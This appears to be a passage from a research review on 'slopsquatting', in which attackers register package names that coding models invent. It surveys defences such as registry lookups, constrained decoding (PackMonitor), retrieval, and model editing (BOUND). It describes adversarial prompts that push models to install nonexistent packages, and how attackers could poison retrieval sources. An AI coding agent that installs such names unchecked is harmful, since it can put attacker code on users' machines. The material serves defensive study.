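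Willison argued in *Hallucinations in code are the least dangerous form of LLM mistakes* (March 2025) that invented names in code do less harm than any other kind of hallucination. A false statement in an essay can go unnoticed, but code that calls a nonexistent function produces an error as soon as it runs. The developer can then fix it, and some agents run their own code and correct such errors without help. Willison worries more about code that runs without errors but does the wrong thing.

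The argument holds well for invented functions in a package the developer has already installed, because outsiders can't normally add functions to somebody else's package. It also holds for package names that nobody has registered. TrendAI, a security company, watched an agent invent a plausible package, and the build then crashed with a "module not found" error. Most invented names probably still fail this way, since only about 1% of those in Churilov's study were registered within roughly six months.

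If an attacker has registered the fabricated name, the installation succeeds and there may be no error. Running the code can also start the attack. In the packages OpenSourceMalware examined, the infection began when a program loaded the package, so turning off npm's installation scripts didn't prevent it. The program might crash later because the package lacks a function the model expected, but by then the malware would already be running.

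Agents that work unattended also weaken the argument. Willison counts their ability to run code and fix errors as an advantage, but it also lets an agent install a package before anyone has read its name. Eriksen expects agents to approve npm's prompt as readily as people do. If an agent installs a malicious package, finds that it doesn't work and switches to another, the finished program may contain no trace of the malicious one. Willison is probably right about ordinary mistakes, but the argument assumes that nobody is registering the invented names on purpose.

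### Registered packages that are still wrong

A name can pass an existence check and lead to the wrong package even when no attacker is involved. Schipper (2026), in *Slopsquatting*, looked up four names from *Names Can Hurt* on September 2, 2026. All four returned 200 from PyPI:

| Name a model gave | What PyPI has under that name | What the user probably wanted |
|---|---|---|
| `pil` | A long-dormant package | `pillow` |
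| `faiss` | A single release from April 2019 | `faiss-cpu` |
| `tabula` | A formatter for text tables, last updated in 2012 | `tabula-py`, which extracts tables from PDFs |
| `haystack` | A tool for searching a program's memory, last updated in 2017 | `haystack-ai`, for building AI applications |

*Names Can Hurt* calls such packages squats or low-quality lookalikes. Those labels seem wrong for `tabula` and `haystack`, which appear to be legitimate projects with a different purpose. They are unlikely to harm anyone, but they show that a name can return a 200 response without belonging to the intended package.

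Schipper also checked every package that coding agents had proposed on one computer in August 2026. Of the 34 distinct names, the only one missing from the registries was a tool that Schipper had written but never published. An early version of the script had also mistaken the words "installation", "both" and "binaries" for package names, and the check passed them because all three are registered on npm. One developer's records can't give an error rate, but they contain both false acceptances and a false rejection.

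### Looking at more than existence

*Names Can Hurt* argues that a lookup needs to be paired with the metadata check described earlier, which a trained classifier carries out. If a package fails either check, the model tries again with more randomness, and if that fails too, a larger model takes over.

The researchers wrote 300 Python requests, 105 of them designed to provoke invented package names. The detector accepted Llama 3.1 8B's first answer for 186 requests. A second try fixed 28 more, and the larger Llama 3.3 70B fixed another 14. In total, the detector accepted answers to 76% of the requests, and the remaining 72 still had a suspicious package. The smaller model ran out of tries on 73% of the hardest group of requests and on none of the data-engineering requests.

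The larger model failed on 71 of the 85 requests it received, often because it invented the same names. The researchers suggest using a model from a different family as the backup, but they didn't test this.

The 76% is hard to interpret because it depends on the detector's own verdicts. If the detector accepted a malicious package, that answer counted as clean. The researchers also report that the share of requests on which the smaller model gave up fell from 79% to 28.7% during development. Much of the drop came from fixing the software that extracted names, which had been flagging ordinary English words, so it doesn't mean the model invented fewer packages.

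The classifier combined 400 decision trees, but a one-line rule worked just as well, with an average F1 score of 0.99 against the classifier's 0.98. The rule accepts a package if its metadata shows either a maintainer or a link to GitHub. The researchers acknowledge that attackers could make their metadata look genuine, but did not test this.

### Restricting output to registered names

*PackMonitor* uses constrained decoding for package names, as Maninger and colleagues did for API requests. When the model begins a `pip install` command in a code block, the software restricts it to the 706,618 names on a list from PyPI. It does not constrain the rest of the answer.

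The researchers tested five open models with 6.7 to 8 billion parameters, running 1,000 rounds per model in which another model wrote tasks meant to provoke invented names. They compared PackMonitor with retrieval grounding and with self-correction, in which the model reviews and rewrites its answer. The table gives the share of package mentions that were fabricated:

| Model | No defence | Retrieval | Self-correction | PackMonitor |
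|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 8.39% | 5.77% | 7.55% | 0% |
| CodeLlama 7B | 6.27% | 5.94% | 3.98% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.71% | 5.15% | 4.22% | 0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 4.93% | 4.79% | 3.93% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 3.25% | 3.33% | 1.95% | 0% |

The zeros follow from PackMonitor's design, because it can only complete names that are on its list. It added between 0.06 and 0.58 seconds to the average answer. The models' scores on HumanEval, a test of short programming problems, did not change, but those problems don't normally call for install commands, so PackMonitor had little opportunity to affect the answers.

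Fine-tuning, which retrains the model on answers without invented packages, had a much larger drawback. On a different set of tasks, it cut DeepSeek-Coder's fabrication rate from 16.14% to 2.66%, but the model's score on the HumanEval coding benchmark fell from 72.6% to 45.7%.

PackMonitor's guarantee covers only install commands in a chat. The researchers did not test it on files that list a project's dependencies or on agents that carry out a whole task. They also didn't measure whether the packages suited the request. PackMonitor would allow `pip install tabula` for someone who needs a different package to read PDFs, because `tabula` is on its list of registered names. Because PackMonitor works one token at a time without going back, a model that starts a wrong name has to finish it as a registered name with the same beginning.

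A name's presence on a list copied from PyPI shows only that someone registered it, so the list also includes any names that attackers have claimed. An older copy would exclude an attacker's recent registration, but also new genuine packages. Updating the copy would add those packages, but might add the attacker's as well. PackMonitor also accepts custom lists, so a company could limit it to packages that its staff have reviewed.

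### Comparing defences that leave the model unchanged

Djire and colleagues compared seven defences on their eight small models, using 1,000 requests for each of Python, JavaScript, Ruby and Rust. The defences were retrieval, self-correction and five ways of choosing tokens. The simplest of the five, greedy decoding, always takes the most likely token. The others adjust the probabilities, for example by comparing the model's early and late layers, or by using a second model to choose the token when the first model's confidence is low.

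Their correction for modules that come with Python changed the results as well as the overall level:

| Defence, Python only | Fabricated, built-in modules counted as real | Fabricated, built-in modules counted as fabricated |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.7% | 32.3% |
| Greedy decoding | 19.3% | 27.4% |
| Self-correction | 19.0% | 28.4% |
| Retrieval | 11.5% | 14.3% |

The usual mistake of counting built-in modules as fabricated adds 7.6 percentage points to the measured fabrication rate with no defence, but only 2.8 with retrieval. A study that made this mistake would therefore overstate the benefit of retrieval as 18.0 points instead of 13.2. It would also rank greedy decoding ahead of self-correction, although the two are nearly equal when built-in modules count as real.

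Across all four languages, retrieval reduced the average fabrication rate from 29.7% to 18.1%, while greedy decoding and self-correction each reduced it to 25.6%. Retrieval had the lowest rate in 19 of the 32 combinations of model and language. In JavaScript, however, it raised the rate for seven of the eight models, and the average across all eight rose by 12.7 points. Djire and colleagues suspect a problem with their npm index or with how they searched it. The method that compares early and late layers raised the overall average to 38.0%, mostly because it failed badly on the two DeepSeek models.

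The researchers also scored whether the suggested packages fitted the task, since a low fabrication rate isn't enough if the remaining suggestions are useless. Greedy decoding scored best, but the ranking leaves out retrieval, the defence with the lowest fabrication rate. In the earlier trial with agent skills, giving models a list of real names mostly replaced invented names with real but unsuitable ones, and retrieval could have had the same effect here.

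The researchers then wrote prompts that told the models to install nonexistent packages. Mistral 7B had the lowest overall rate on ordinary prompts, from 7.6% to 24.9% depending on the language, but its rate rose to between 46.6% and 76.6% on these prompts. Greedy decoding barely helped, since it gives the model no evidence that a name in the prompt is false. Either retrieval or self-correction gave the lowest rate in 29 of the 32 combinations. The best result came from Gemma 4B in Python, where retrieval cut the rate from 77.2% to 11.4%.

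Every planted name was missing from the registries when Djire and colleagues chose it. If an attacker had registered one before the researchers built their index, retrieval could have offered it to the model as a real package, and the scoring would have counted it as correct. The researchers acknowledge that attackers can poison a retrieval system's source, but they didn't measure how often this would succeed.

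### Editing the model

Liu and colleagues changed the models themselves, but much less than fine-tuning does. Their method, BOUND, finds the five parts of a model that most affect how likely it is to name invented packages rather than real ones. It adds a small set of new parameters there and trains only those. The training rewards real packages, penalises invented ones, and keeps the model's other answers close to what they were.

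They tested three open models with 6.7 to 8 billion parameters on prompts that had produced an invented package in more than half of five attempts. Each edit used 50 of these prompts, and the rest served as a test. The averages, counted per mention, were:

| Task | Before editing | After editing | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommending packages, new prompts | 44.2% | 15.3% | 65% |
| Writing install commands | 33.4% | 22.0% | 34% |
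| Writing code | 26.2% | 22.8% | 13% |

The starting rates are high because the researchers chose the most troublesome prompts. The edit helped most with the task it was trained on and much less with writing code, which is what developers mainly use these models for. Liu and colleagues suggest that it helped less with code because invented names there mostly come from import lines, which the training did not cover.

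Some competing methods had lower fabrication rates because they damaged the model. After conventional fine-tuning, Llama 3.1 invented no packages in its install commands, but it named no real ones either. BOUND avoided this problem. The share of answers containing at least one real package stayed level or rose on average in all three tasks, though this measure doesn't test whether the package was the right one.

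Like Krishna and colleagues, the study counts a package as real only if it was released before the model's knowledge cutoff. This excludes names that attackers register later, which is an advantage over defences that check a live registry. But a malicious package released before the cutoff would count as real, and the training could teach the model to recommend it. The model would also learn nothing about genuine packages released after the cutoff.

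### What registries can do

A registry can block anyone from claiming a name. PyPI does this with a list of prohibited names and rules against names too similar to existing ones. Churilov's original list had 109 Python names, according to Schipper, so PyPI's rules blocked 68 and left 41 open. On npm, the two unusable names outside the Ember project's scope were a real package and a name under an npm security hold.

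Blocking a short list of names could cover a large share of fabricated mentions, since the names that all five of Churilov's models invented made up 42% of them. But that would leave all the other invented names open, and new models may produce different ones. Honest developers also couldn't use the blocked names later.

How a registry blocks a name affects later existence checks. A prohibited name has no package, so a lookup should still correctly return 404. But a name reserved with an empty placeholder will pass the check.

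Attackers can also exploit the names of a company's internal packages. Some installers search private and public registries together and may choose a public package over a private one with the same name because its version number is higher. In 2021, the researcher Alex Birsan reported using this weakness, called dependency confusion, to get test code into more than 35 companies, including Apple and Microsoft. A model could suggest a name that matches a company's private package, though there seems to be no documented attack of this kind. Companies can reduce the risk by using scopes and setting their installers to fetch internal packages only from the private registry.

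Registries also remove malicious packages once someone reports them, but this is slow when an attacker uses many accounts. Sonatype found that the accounts in the August 2026 campaign had random-looking names and published only a few packages each, so npm may have to find and review each account separately while the attacker creates more. Removal doesn't repair computers that have already run the code. The malware in that campaign kept running after installation ended, and Sonatype advises treating any affected machine as compromised.
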